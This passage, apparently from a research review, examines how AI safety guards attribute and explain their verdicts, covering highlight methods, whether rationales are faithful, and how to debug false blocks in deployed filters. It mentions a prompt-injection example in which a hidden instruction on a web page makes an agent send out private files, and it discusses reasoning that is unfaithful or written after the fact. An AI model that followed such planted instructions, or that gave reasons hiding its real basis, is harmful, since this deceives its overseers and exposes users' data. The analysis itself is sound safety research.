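The resulting guard is trained to detect when an answer has become unsafe, not to find the words responsible. If the letter went on with "Yours sincerely", the training data would label that unsafe too. An operator could stop the answer at the point the guard detects, or show a reviewer to start reading there, but highlighting everything after that point would mark a lot of harmless text.

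To test the boundary, the team had people pick the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. Many harmful answers are harmful from the start, so judging how hard the task was would also require the score of a simple rule that always flags the first sentence. The guard was less precise when the text included a model's reasoning before its answer. In 569 such texts, it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. In both tests, people judged where the harm began, so the results provide little evidence about which words moved the guard's score.

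### Evidence spread across a conversation

Sometimes no single message fully explains a verdict. A user might ask a chatbot what makes a bank's emails look official, then ask for phrases that banks often use, and finally write, "Now turn that into a message asking customers to confirm their passwords." The last message is suspicious, but the earlier ones supplied the material for the fraud.

Subramanian and colleagues built MTAG-Probe for conversations like this, along with MTAG-Bench, a collection of 4,167 conversations for training and testing it. Most of the conversations are synthetic. To find out which messages mattered, the researchers replaced one user message with a neutral one, such as "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?" They left the user's other messages unchanged, had the chatbot answer again, and used a judge model to score the harm:

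Δ = unsafe score before the replacement − unsafe score after it

A drop in score of at least 0.40 counted as strong evidence that the message had contributed, and a drop between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak evidence. If replacing the second message in the bank example lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.35, Δ would be 0.50 and the message would get a strong label. The researchers tested spans within messages in the same way, substituting phrases like "the general topic being discussed". They also replaced some passages they expected to be irrelevant and used them as negative examples if the score changed by less than 0.15. If rerunning the unedited conversation did not reproduce the original score exactly, they discarded the trial, because the edit might not have caused any change in score.

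These labels appear more reliable than a language model's assessment. Both human annotators agreed that the outcome was at least partly unsafe in 84.2% of cases where replaying a test conversation had produced strong evidence, compared with 41.9% of cases that only a language model had confirmed as unsafe.

The replays show what made the chatbot give a harmful answer, but a guard may react to something else. In the bank example, the phrases in the second message might have enabled the fraud while a guard reacted only to "passwords". The labels are evidence about the guard's verdict only to the extent that the guard responds to the same words as the chatbot.

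MTAG-Probe encodes each message separately, then uses a second network to relate the messages to one another. Three heads produce a verdict on the conversation, a score for each user message and a score for each of the user's words. The word scores also depend on the rest of the conversation, so "that" in the final message of the example could score high because of what came before.

### Finding the right messages

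Subramanian and colleagues compared MTAG-Probe with two language models asked to identify the evidence: the chatbot that had taken part in the conversation and a separate safety judge. In 250 test conversations, MTAG-Probe picked the right messages with an F1 of 63.6, compared with 35.6 for the chatbot and 39.5 for the judge. Both were small models by current standards, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may understate what a stronger model could do.

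The judge marked too much. Its first choice was correct in 83% of the conversations with labelled evidence, almost as often as MTAG-Probe's (85%). But in the 150 conversations without labelled evidence, the judge still marked at least one message 94.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the chatbot and 28.7% for MTAG-Probe. In the hard harmless conversations, MTAG-Probe wrongly marked 19.8% of individual user messages, but at least one message in 42.2% of conversations. Longer conversations are more likely to count as false attributions because a single wrongly marked message is enough.

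MTAG-Probe's F1 is 91.5 for spans and 63.6 for messages, but a high F1 is easier to achieve for spans. In a closely related part of the test data, 82.4% of the characters that could be scored belonged to labelled evidence. With that proportion, marking every character would give an F1 of about 90. This is consistent with the deletion tests described earlier, in which choosing the right messages mattered much more than choosing the exact words.

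Most of those messages came before the user's final request. Deleting words only from the final request flipped 2.2% of MTAG-Probe's verdicts. Leaving that request intact and deleting the same total number of words from earlier messages flipped 35.7%, compared with 11.0% for random words. A block notice that quoted only the last message would therefore often omit the words that most affected the verdict.

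The choice of messages also depends on their wording. When Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased the user's messages without changing their meaning, the message F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9 on the larger test set. Two users who asked for the same thing in different words could get quite different explanations.

### Good detection without good attribution

One might expect the guard that recognizes unsafe conversations best to be best at pointing out the evidence as well. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by removing parts of MTAG-Probe or of its training:

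| Version | Detection | Message F1 | Span F1 | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.5 | 61.9 | 91.4 | 48.4% |
| Encoder left unchanged in training | 96.1 | 59.7 | 94.9 | 45.1% |
| All heads trained from the start | 95.0 | 55.8 | 94.6 | 31.3% |
| Messages not related to one another | 97.5 | 50.6 | 92.8 | 17.0% |
| Trained only on verdicts | 96.3 | 6.8 | 58.3 | 4.9% |

Detection scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect, and the last column shows the effect of deleting the top-scoring 15% of the user's words. Every reduced version detected unsafe conversations slightly better than the full model. The version with the best detection score did not relate the messages to one another, and deleting its top-scoring words flipped only about a third as many verdicts as it did for the full model. A company that chose its guard by detection alone would have picked that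 version and got highlights that were much less useful.

In the version shown in the last row, the heads that score messages and words had not been trained, so there was no reason to expect their scores to be meaningful. LIME or leave-one-out might still have explained that version's verdicts well. The flip rates also depend partly on the detector. If a version bases its verdict on many messages, deleting 15% of the words may not change the verdict, however well the words are chosen. Each version was also trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

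Span F1 is also a poor indicator of faithfulness here. Three of the reduced versions scored higher on it than the full model but flipped fewer verdicts.

### One explanation for two guards

An operator that already uses another guard might add MTAG-Probe just for the highlights. Subramanian and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma on Geometry, a separate collection that includes 8,057 harmful conversations. They took the conversations each guard had judged unsafe, deleted 15% of the user's words, and ran the guard again:

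| Words deleted | Llama Guard verdicts flipped | ShieldGemma verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's choice | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Random | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| Chosen by a list of risky words | 7.2% | 7.0% |

MTAG-Probe clearly found words that mattered to guards it had not been trained to explain. But its only input is the conversation, so it would highlight the same words whichever guard had blocked the conversation, and even if neither had. If Llama Guard and ShieldGemma reacted to different words, the same highlights could not faithfully explain both. An operator could check each explanation with a deletion test on the actual guard. Based on these figures, that check would fail for about half of Llama Guard's blocks and over two thirds of ShieldGemma's, though some of the failures might be due to repeated evidence.

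The two guards often disagreed about the verdict itself. Llama Guard flagged 926 of the harmful conversations and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029, but both flagged only 255, or 15% of the 1,700 that at least one of them flagged. If they had flagged conversations independently at the same rates, about 118 would still have overlapped. Most of the blocks in this collection would therefore have disappeared if the operator had switched to the other guard, and a user could not learn this from a highlighted phrase.

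Some disagreements of this kind come from policy. In the Qwen team's comparison, the guard WildGuard scored a verdict F1 of 89.4 on the strictly labelled Aegis prompts and 72.1 on OpenAI's more permissive set. The smaller ShieldGemma showed the opposite pattern, scoring 70.3 on Aegis and 82.1 on OpenAI's set. The team found that guards and test sets differed more over prompts than over answers. It suspects that some test sets label borderline prompts safe because the model may still answer safely, while others label them unsafe so that they are blocked before the model answers.

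Which words a guard should mark depends on the policy. Whether "kill" is evidence in a question about a video game, for example, depends on whether the policy covers fictional violence, so a guard trained to mark words under one policy may mark the wrong ones under another. Changing the instructions may not help. Piano and colleagues found that their models kept using REMEDy's categories even when told to use different ones.

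MTAG-Probe can also mark only the user's words. It takes the chatbot's replies into account but can't highlight them, and Subramanian and colleagues note that this leaves out cases where a reply, a retrieved document or a tool's output contributed to the harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, and a hidden instruction on the page makes the agent send out private files. Any words MTAG-Probe marked would have to come from the user's harmless request.

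## Does a written rationale explain the verdict?

A rationale can connect a text to a written rule, but many guards are language models and can write a fluent reason for any verdict, including a wrong one. It is much harder to tell whether the reason influenced the verdict.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A written reason can therefore affect the verdict only if it comes first. Llama Guard's category code, for example, comes after the word "unsafe" and so can't affect it. Even a reason that comes first may have no effect, because the prompt alone may determine the verdict, and the guard may then write a reason that fits.

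In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards to reason before judging, using 127,000 examples with 460,000 written reasoning steps, and then trained them further on hard examples. Across 13 benchmarks, the version with 8 billion parameters beat Llama Guard 3, which is the same size, by an average of 20.84% in F1. The guard in *RSafe* (2025) also reasons before it judges, but it learns to do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts.

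OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before giving a verdict, and it receives its policy at run time with the text to judge. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. A developer might give gpt-oss-safeguard this policy: "Block requests for help interfering with software on other people's computers. Allow debugging of the user's own programs." Given the Python question, the model might reason that the user is debugging their own program, and allow it. A developer who disagreed could reword the policy and run the question again without retraining the model.

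*OMNIGUARD*, by Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), describes guards for text, images, video and audio that return a safety label, the violated categories and a written critique. In the format Zhu and colleagues used to create the training critiques, the explanation comes last. A guard that follows this order writes its label before the critique, so the critique can't be a step towards the label, although Zhu and colleagues call it an "explicit intermediate representation of the model's decision process".

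### How guards learn to give reasons

Most safety datasets contain only texts and labels, so developers usually have a larger model write the reasons. For OmniGuard, the larger models received each item with its correct label and categories and had to explain why the label was right, so they never had to work out the answer. A guard trained on these explanations learns to justify known answers rather than to reason its way to an answer.

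OpenAI instead rewarded Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that preceded gpt-oss-safeguard, for reaching the same judgments as human experts. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on the wording of the reasoning in the released gpt-oss-safeguard models. It cites a position paper in which it and other labs urge developers to consider how their choices affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. The concern is that a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to produce it regardless of what the model is actually doing.

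But nothing in training removes mistakes from the reasoning either. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. In the example above, the model might allow the Python question by citing an exception for "educational use" that the developer never wrote. A reader would notice only by comparing the reasoning with the policy.

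The labels are often wrong as well. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of the texts, Safety Reasoner on 52.2%, and the thinking version of the general-purpose model GPT-5 on 43.2%. More than half of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's answers therefore had at least one wrong label, and each came with reasoning. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

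### The same guard without its reasoning

If reasoning drives a guard's verdicts, removing it might be expected to make them worse. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this using GuardReasoner's own training data. He trained the same base model twice, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict. The scores are F1 averaged over three kinds of task and three training runs:

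| Base model | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model and lowered T5's score. Na puts less weight on the T5 result because that type of model may be bad at producing a verdict after a long text. He also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that writes no text. It scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation. Na extends the finding to models with 3 billion parameters, but there he compared a published reasoning guard with LeanGuard, so reasoning was not the only difference.

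Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. Adding ordinary reasoning lowered the verdict F1 in all nine combinations, in one case from 81.25 to 52.61. They attribute this to the usual training method, which weights every token equally, so a long passage of reasoning counts far more than the one-word verdict. When they averaged the errors separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts of the output, the guard with ordinary reasoning did better in eight of the nine combinations. The usual method may also have hurt the performance of Na's reasoning guards.

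Zhu and colleagues found the opposite of what Na found. Training OmniGuard on critiques as well as labels raised its average F1 from 75.7 to 77.2 on text and from 79.8 to 81.4 on video. If the critique comes after the label, this improvement can't come from the model reasoning before it decides. Learning to write critiques probably changed how the model represents its input, which also improved its labels. A company could therefore train a guard on critiques, turn them off in use, and perhaps keep much of the benefit.

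Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that a guard ignores its reasoning, because the guard may use reasoning to reach a verdict it could also have reached without it. Na's comparison shows that a guard can do well on current benchmarks without reasoning. He suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy, and expects reasoning to help more when a policy requires several steps, combines rules or calls for looking something up. Long company policies with exceptions fit this description, and readers need a rationale most when a guard applies such policies.

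Reasoning can make a guard's verdicts harder to explain. When Na set the thresholds to flag only 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. He attributes this gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1. Such scores make near misses harder to see and deletion tests less sensitive.

### Is the verdict settled in advance?

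Na also looked for signs that the reasoning guard's verdict was fixed before the reasoning began. He had the guard generate new reasoning several times for each input, and taking the majority verdict changed the result for only 5.08% of inputs. He then trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the guard's internal state at the moment of decision, and applied it to earlier states. The classifier's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard fixes its verdict before it writes the reasoning, and that the reasoning only justifies that verdict.

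Neither result is strong enough for that conclusion. A guard that reasons well should reach the same verdict each time, so we would expect stable verdicts whether or not the reasoning matters. An average can also hide changes in both directions. If confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.4 on one prompt and rose from 0.4 to 0.9 on another, the average would stay at 0.65. And even if a classifier can infer a likely verdict from an early state, the guard may still revise it. The results do show that the exact wording of the reasoning rarely matters, so any single phrase in it deserves little weight.

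A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes too. Suppose a guard writes, "Here 'kill' means ending a program, so the request is harmless," and allows the Python question. A tester could replace this sentence with "The user wants to hurt someone" and let the guard continue. If it still allows the question, the original sentence was probably not needed for the verdict. If it now blocks the question, the guard does at least use its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues used this kind of test on general language models in 2023, cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The test has the same weakness as a deletion test, because the guard might never have written the inserted sentence itself.

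Reasoning can also influence a verdict and still leave out its main cause. In another 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" for new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Similarly, a guard that had learned to flag a certain dialect or topic more often could give reasons about the user's intent without mentioning the dialect or topic. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of more recent models, most of them from 2025, as showing that models' stated reasons can be inconsistent, made up after the fact or only weakly connected to their decisions.

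### When the reason contradicts the verdict

Some failures are visible without any experiment. A guard may describe a request as dangerous but label it safe, which Wang and colleagues call under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the guard's reasoning contains no objection to the text, but the guard blocks it anyway. For the Python question, the guard would write that the user is only ending a program and then label the request "unsafe".

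Wang and colleagues measure these failures with two scores. One rates how well the reason applies the written policy to the text, which is close to policy correctness. The other rates whether the verdict follows from the reason. They combine the two in a weighted average:

consistency = λ × (reason fits the policy) + (1 − λ) × (verdict follows from the reason)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. A language model gives the scores, from 1 to 10. When it rates whether the verdict follows from the reason, for instance, it gives 1 to 3 points if the two flatly contradict each other, and it deducts points from a "harmful" verdict if the reason names no specific harm.

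The guard model ConsisGuard learned from reasons that another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote after being given the correct answer. Its training data included only reasons with high consistency scores. A further step identified the parts of the guard's network most involved in writing the reason and in deciding the verdict, then trained those parts to behave as they did in consistent examples. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training raised the average consistency on prompts from 8.02 to 9.39 and the verdict F1 from 69.94 to 81.58. Without the further step, the scores were 9.11 and 81.10.

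Small differences in the consistency score call for caution, because the paper reports the untrained model's score on the same kind of task as 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another. That gap of 0.37 points is larger than the 0.28 gained from the further step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judging model may be biased and that more human checks would help. They also used the score to select the training examples, so the guard may partly have learned to write text that the judging model scores highly.

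High consistency doesn't guarantee good verdicts. The version trained without the selected reasons scored 9.13 for consistency, slightly higher than the 9.11 for the version without the further step, but its F1 was more than five points lower. The consistency score also doesn't measure faithfulness. If a guard blocked every text containing "kill" and cited the violence policy each time, the judge would probably give its rationale a low score for the Python question, but would have no reason to do so for a real threat, even though the same keyword triggered both verdicts.

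Contradictions are still useful to an operator. Wang and colleagues found that verdicts were less accurate for texts with lower consistency scores, so a system could send blocks with contradictory reasons to a human reviewer. This works even if the reasons are not faithful, because the system treats a mismatch only as a warning sign.

### Arguing both sides

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu tried to prevent a guard from committing to a verdict too early. Their guard, ARBITER, first writes the best argument that a prompt is safe and the best argument that it is unsafe. It then compares the two in a short deliberation, chooses one, and returns a label with the exact phrases it marks as unsafe. For the Python question, it might write that the user is debugging a program, then that the user wants to sabotage one, and then choose the first reading as the better fit for the text. The arguments are short.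 When the researchers generated them for training, they limited each argument to 24 tokens and the deliberation to 40.

The model that would become ARBITER wrote its own training arguments without seeing the correct label, so its reasons were not written to fit a known answer. However, the researchers set the winner in each training example to match the correct label, whatever the deliberation had concluded. When the deliberation had reached the wrong answer, the example taught the model to write one conclusion and announce the other. The researchers added a training term that pulls the deliberation towards the correct side, which should reduce such conflicts.

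ARBITER's written reasoning does not always match its verdict. Two people read its reasoning for 200 prompts, half of them safe. The reasoning agreed with the final label in about 85% of cases. In the rest, it supported the opposite label or, perhaps, neither label clearly. It agreed with the correct label in about 80% of cases. On the full test set, the same version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 13.5% of safe prompts and missed 14.0% of unsafe ones, so its labels would be right about 86% of the time on a balanced sample. The labels thus seem to have been more accurate than the reasoning that came before them, which suggests that they also depend on something ARBITER does not write down.

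Islam and colleagues describe ARBITER's explanations as faithful, but their test covers only the phrases in the final output. They took unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly blocked, deleted the phrases it had listed, and ran it again. These are the average probabilities it then gave to "unsafe":

| Phrases deleted | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
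| 2 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| all | 0.19 | 0.56 |

In each column, ARBITER was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. The pattern resembles LEG's, with a steep fall on AEGIS2.0 and a much smaller one on WildGuardMix, where the average stayed above one half even after every listed phrase was deleted. As with LEG, the researchers report no random deletions for comparison, though the phrases on AEGIS2.0 very probably matter. The test also doesn't show whether the two arguments or the deliberation affected the verdict. Someone could test this by swapping in arguments from another prompt, or reversing the deliberation's conclusion, and checking whether the label changes.

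The accuracy results don't settle this either. ARBITER had a higher verdict F1 than a version without reasoning in eight of nine combinations of training and test data. But ARBITER used a new training method, while that version used the standard one. Islam and colleagues didn't train a version without reasoning using the new method, so the improvement could come from the method alone.

### Reasons rebuilt from hidden states

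ARBITER took almost ten seconds per prompt when it processed prompts one at a time, because writing out arguments is slow. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) therefore built LR-Guard, which replaces the written arguments with 32 special tokens that have no readable content. Eight stand for the safe argument, eight for the unsafe one and 16 for the deliberation. LR-Guard processes all of them in a single pass, as lists of numbers, and then writes its verdict. Training made these numbers resemble the ones inside its teacher, ARBITER, as ARBITER writes the corresponding text. LR-Guard took about half a second per prompt, 19 times faster than ARBITER, and was about as accurate.

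If someone asks for the reasoning, a separate component turns LR-Guard's hidden states into text after the verdict and never passes that text back to the guard. The rebuilt texts scored between 0.83 and 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, for similarity in meaning to ARBITER's reasoning. Islam and colleagues present this as evidence that people can inspect LR-Guard's reasoning.

The score measures how well one model imitates another model's text. The component that writes the text was trained to reproduce ARBITER's arguments, and it receives the user's prompt as well as the hidden states. Given the question "How do I kill a Python process?", it could easily predict without using the hidden states that ARBITER would mention debugging on one side and sabotage on the other. A fair check would give it blank hidden states, or ones from another prompt, and measure how much the score falls. If the score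 hardly fell, the text would mostly summarize what one could say about the prompt.

LR-Guard and ARBITER must also have given different verdicts on some AEGIS2.0 prompts, because their average F1 scores were 88.0 and 87.2. For those prompts, even a perfect copy of ARBITER's reasoning would support a verdict that LR-Guard did not give. The 85% agreement shows that ARBITER's reasoning is an imperfect guide even to its own verdicts.

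Two texts can have a high similarity score but support opposite verdicts. For example, "The request is probably harmless because the user is debugging" and "The request is probably harmful because the user is not debugging" share a topic and most of their words. One person therefore compared 100 rebuilt texts with the originals. The essential meaning survived in 89% of the safe arguments, 95% of the unsafe arguments and 84% of the deliberations, but all three parts kept their meaning in only 72% of the texts. The rebuilt deliberation matched LR-Guard's verdict in 85% of them.

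Islam and colleagues have better evidence that the 32 tokens influence the verdict. They replaced the guard's hidden states for one prompt with those from another prompt of similar length. States from a prompt with the same correct label raised the guard's average confidence in that label, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. This doesn't show that the rebuilt text describes what the tokens contain. If the researchers had also rebuilt the text after each swap, they could have checked whether it changed along with the verdict.

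### What rationales can say that highlights cannot

Many verdicts depend on something a highlight can't show. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I want to fly" next to a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they may suggest suicide, and a rationale can explain the connection in a sentence. A rationale can also point out something missing, such as permission to test another company's network, or mention copyright when a user asks for a whole novel to be reproduced. It can name the rule and explain why an exception doesn't apply, whereas a reader given only a rule identifier, like AdaGuard's, has to work that out.

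These advantages don't depend on faithfulness, because anyone with the policy can check whether the cited rule exists and whether the text breaks it. Na accepts that reasoning is useful for audits in this way, and suggests using a fast guard for the verdict and writing a reason only on request. Such a reason is a justification written after the verdict, perhaps by a different model, and the operator should label it that way in the log.

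The evidence is much weaker for reading rationales as accounts of how the guard decided. ARBITER's reasoning disagreed with its own label in about one case in seven, and agreement in the other cases may only mean that the guard wrote a reason to match. A developer who wants to know the cause can treat the rationale as a prediction and test it. Suppose a guard blocks the Python question and writes that the user may be attacking someone else's computer:

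| Change to the question | Verdict if the rationale is right | Verdict if "kill" was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add "on my own laptop" | safe | unsafe |
| Replace "kill" with "end" | unsafe | safe |

The developer should run each version several times, because a guard that writes new reasoning on each run may reach different verdicts. The new rationales are also worth reading. If the guard still returns "unsafe" after the developer adds "on my own laptop", but now writes that the user may damage their own files, the new rationale is probably another justification for a block that had some other cause.

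## Does attribution help developers and red teams find a filter's errors?

Suppose the programmer reports the blocked Python question. A category and a highlighted word give the guard's developers somewhere to start looking for the fault. But even a faithful highlight on "kill" doesn't show whether they should change the training data, the policy or the threshold. To find that out, they have to change the question in small ways and run the guard again.

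### Which system refused?

The developers first need to confirm that the guard blocked the question, because the main model may have declined it instead. On their own system, they can check that the guard's score, 0.72, is above the threshold of 0.5. Customers of an outside service have less information. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, explains that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals are both marked "refusal". A named category such as "cyber" points to a classifier, but the category field can be empty.

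An application can also hide a block by passing the request to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's current documentation, its servers may then send the rest of the conversation directly to the second model for about an hour. If the second of ten turns is blocked, the weaker model could write nine of the answers, while a log that counted only blocks would show one block. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to record which model wrote each answer, not just which model they requested.

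Mixing the two models' answers can distort a benchmark score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it, for a combined score of 22.0%. If the combined score counts every task equally, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. The separate scores don't isolate the filter's effect either, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

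A safeguard that works in secret prevents this first step. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less helpful, without notice, to people who seemed to be developing competing AI models. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or a safeguard had interfered. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reports the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocking a model that turns "a bit dumb" when it gets to the AI part of Alzheimer's research. The day after launch, Anthropic announced that it would make these interventions visible.

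### What to record

For every block, developers should log the category, score, threshold, date, filter version and full text the filter received. Outside customers often can't get the score or version, so the date matters more to them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and being switched to the older model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have changed the classifier in between, or the result may vary from one attempt to the next. A customer who had tried a fix in those few days might have wrongly credited it with the improvement.

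The complete text matters because the trigger may be in a part the user never sees. Claburn quotes a bug report about Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, by Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. The classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, reports in its blog post *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) that Famulare concluded the classifier was reacting to text Claude Code sends with every message, including standing instructions and the names of connected tools. One of those names contained "Global_Burden_of_Disease".

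Highlighting the word "hello!" could not have revealed that. Famulare's explanation is plausible, and someone could test it by disconnecting the tool and sending the same greeting again. The Python question might also have a hidden trigger. Anthropic warns that encoded strings and git commit hashes (long codes that identify saved versions of a program) can cause false positives in the filters on its earlier Sonnet 4.5 model. If the programmer had pasted in an error log, the developers would have to check the log before blaming the word "kill".

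Developers should also run each test in a new conversation. Bricken and colleagues note that flagged text stays in the conversation's history and triggers the block again when the user resubmits the request. In the old conversation, a harmless rewording could therefore be blocked because of the original question, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the word they replaced had not caused the block.

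### Sorting blocks by subject

Sorting many blocks by category or subject shows where the errors cluster. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a self-published test, an unnamed tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in a standard exam collection:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
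| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The problem clearly lay in biology, chemistry and medicine. The classifier blocked more of the school biology questions than the virology ones (15 versus 11), so the tester also concluded that it couldn't distinguish school biology from research. But that difference may be chance, and the classifier may have been applying its policy correctly, since Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

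The zero for computer security is also ambiguous. A well-adjusted filter would allow these harmless questions, but so would a filter that recognized nothing about computer security. Telling the two apart requires harmful test items. The sample of 15 questions is also small, so a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of such questions would have about a 9% chance of blocking none of them.

In a larger audit from June 9 to 12, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 questions from a collection of consumer health searches into Fable 5, each once in a new session (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The classifier sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 and stopped another 21 answers partway through. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

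Both figures can be right, because one counts health questions and the other counts sessions of every kind. If a tenth of all sessions each consisted of one health question, and no other session triggered the filter, the overall rate would be 4.9%. A filter can therefore have a low overall rate and still be nearly useless for one group of users.

The audit also shows how much can be learned by counting words. The classifier diverted 27 of 30 questions containing "cancer", 21 of 22 containing "survive" and 47 of 54 containing "cured". It diverted 63.1% of questions about prognosis or severity, but only 1 of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. These patterns overlap. "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" contains two of the words and asks about prognosis, so its diversion is evidence for all three explanations. "Does a lump mean cancer?" got a full answer, so the word "cancer" was not always enough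 to cause a diversion. Adiniaev and colleagues say that their design cannot identify what the classifier reacted to, but that a controlled rephrasing test could.

### Finding the trigger and testing it with pairs

The developers of the Python filter can run that kind of test by deleting each word in turn, which gives "kill" a credit of 0.64, nearly the whole score. They can also reveal the question from left to right and watch the score. Lek and colleagues did this with XSTest prompts in steps of 10% and found that existing guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty when a single fragment appeared.

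A jump in the score at "kill" is not necessarily a mistake, because "How do I kill" might continue with a person's name. If the score then drops from 0.70 at "kill" to 0.12 at "a Python process", the filter is using the context, but if it stays near 0.70, the filter is not accounting for the words that make the question harmless.

Both methods examine one text. To learn whether the filter makes the same mistake generally, developers write minimal pairs, which are texts that differ as little as possible. One kind of pair keeps the suspected word and changes the meaning, and the other keeps the meaning and changes the word. Combining them gives four questions, shown here with invented scores:

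| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With "kill" | How do I kill a Python process that won't stop? 0.72 | How do I kill a neighbour who won't stop? 0.80 |
| Without "kill" | How do I end a Python process that won't stop? 0.10 | How do I murder a neighbour who won't stop? 0.15 |

Using "kill" raises the score by 0.62 in the harmless column and 0.65 in the harmful one, an average of about 0.64. Changing the meaning from harmless to harmful raises it by 0.08 in the first row and 0.05 in the second, an average of about 0.07. This filter responds almost entirely to the word, whereas a filter that recognized intent would show the opposite pattern. The table also shows that the filter allows the question about murder, a more serious error that the programmer's complaint could not have revealed.

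The developers need many such sets, because an unusual phrase could skew any one of them. They also need to write the pairs themselves, because naturally occurring pairs rarely differ in only one way. For example, Fable 5's classifier diverted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?". These differ by one word, but Adiniaev and colleagues point out that they are different medical questions. Each was also asked only once, so the difference in outcome might not be repeatable.

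Another approach is to add suspicious words to harmless text and see whether errors increase. Lek and colleagues did this with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian flagged more of the prompts as the number of such words grew, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

### Choosing a repair

Making the filter ignore "kill" would be the quickest repair, but it would also let a real threat through. The Python question would score about 0.08 and pass. The threat against the neighbour gets 0.65 of its 0.80 from the same word, so it would fall to about 0.15 and pass too. The filter would be no better at recognizing violence, so it would still miss "murder". The exemption would replace a false block, which users report, with a missed threat, which they have no reason to report. Exempting the longer phrase "kill a Python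 process" would do less damage, but the filter would still block "kill a background job" and every other harmless use nobody had listed.

Raising the threshold to 0.75 would allow the Python question and still block the threat with "kill". It would also allow every harmful text that scores between 0.50 and 0.75, and the developers can't know how many there are without testing the filter on a collection of harmful texts. A new threshold makes sense if the filter usually scores harmful texts higher than harmless ones and only the threshold is wrong. Here it scores a harmless question higher than a request for help with murder, so any threshold that blocks the request also blocks the question.

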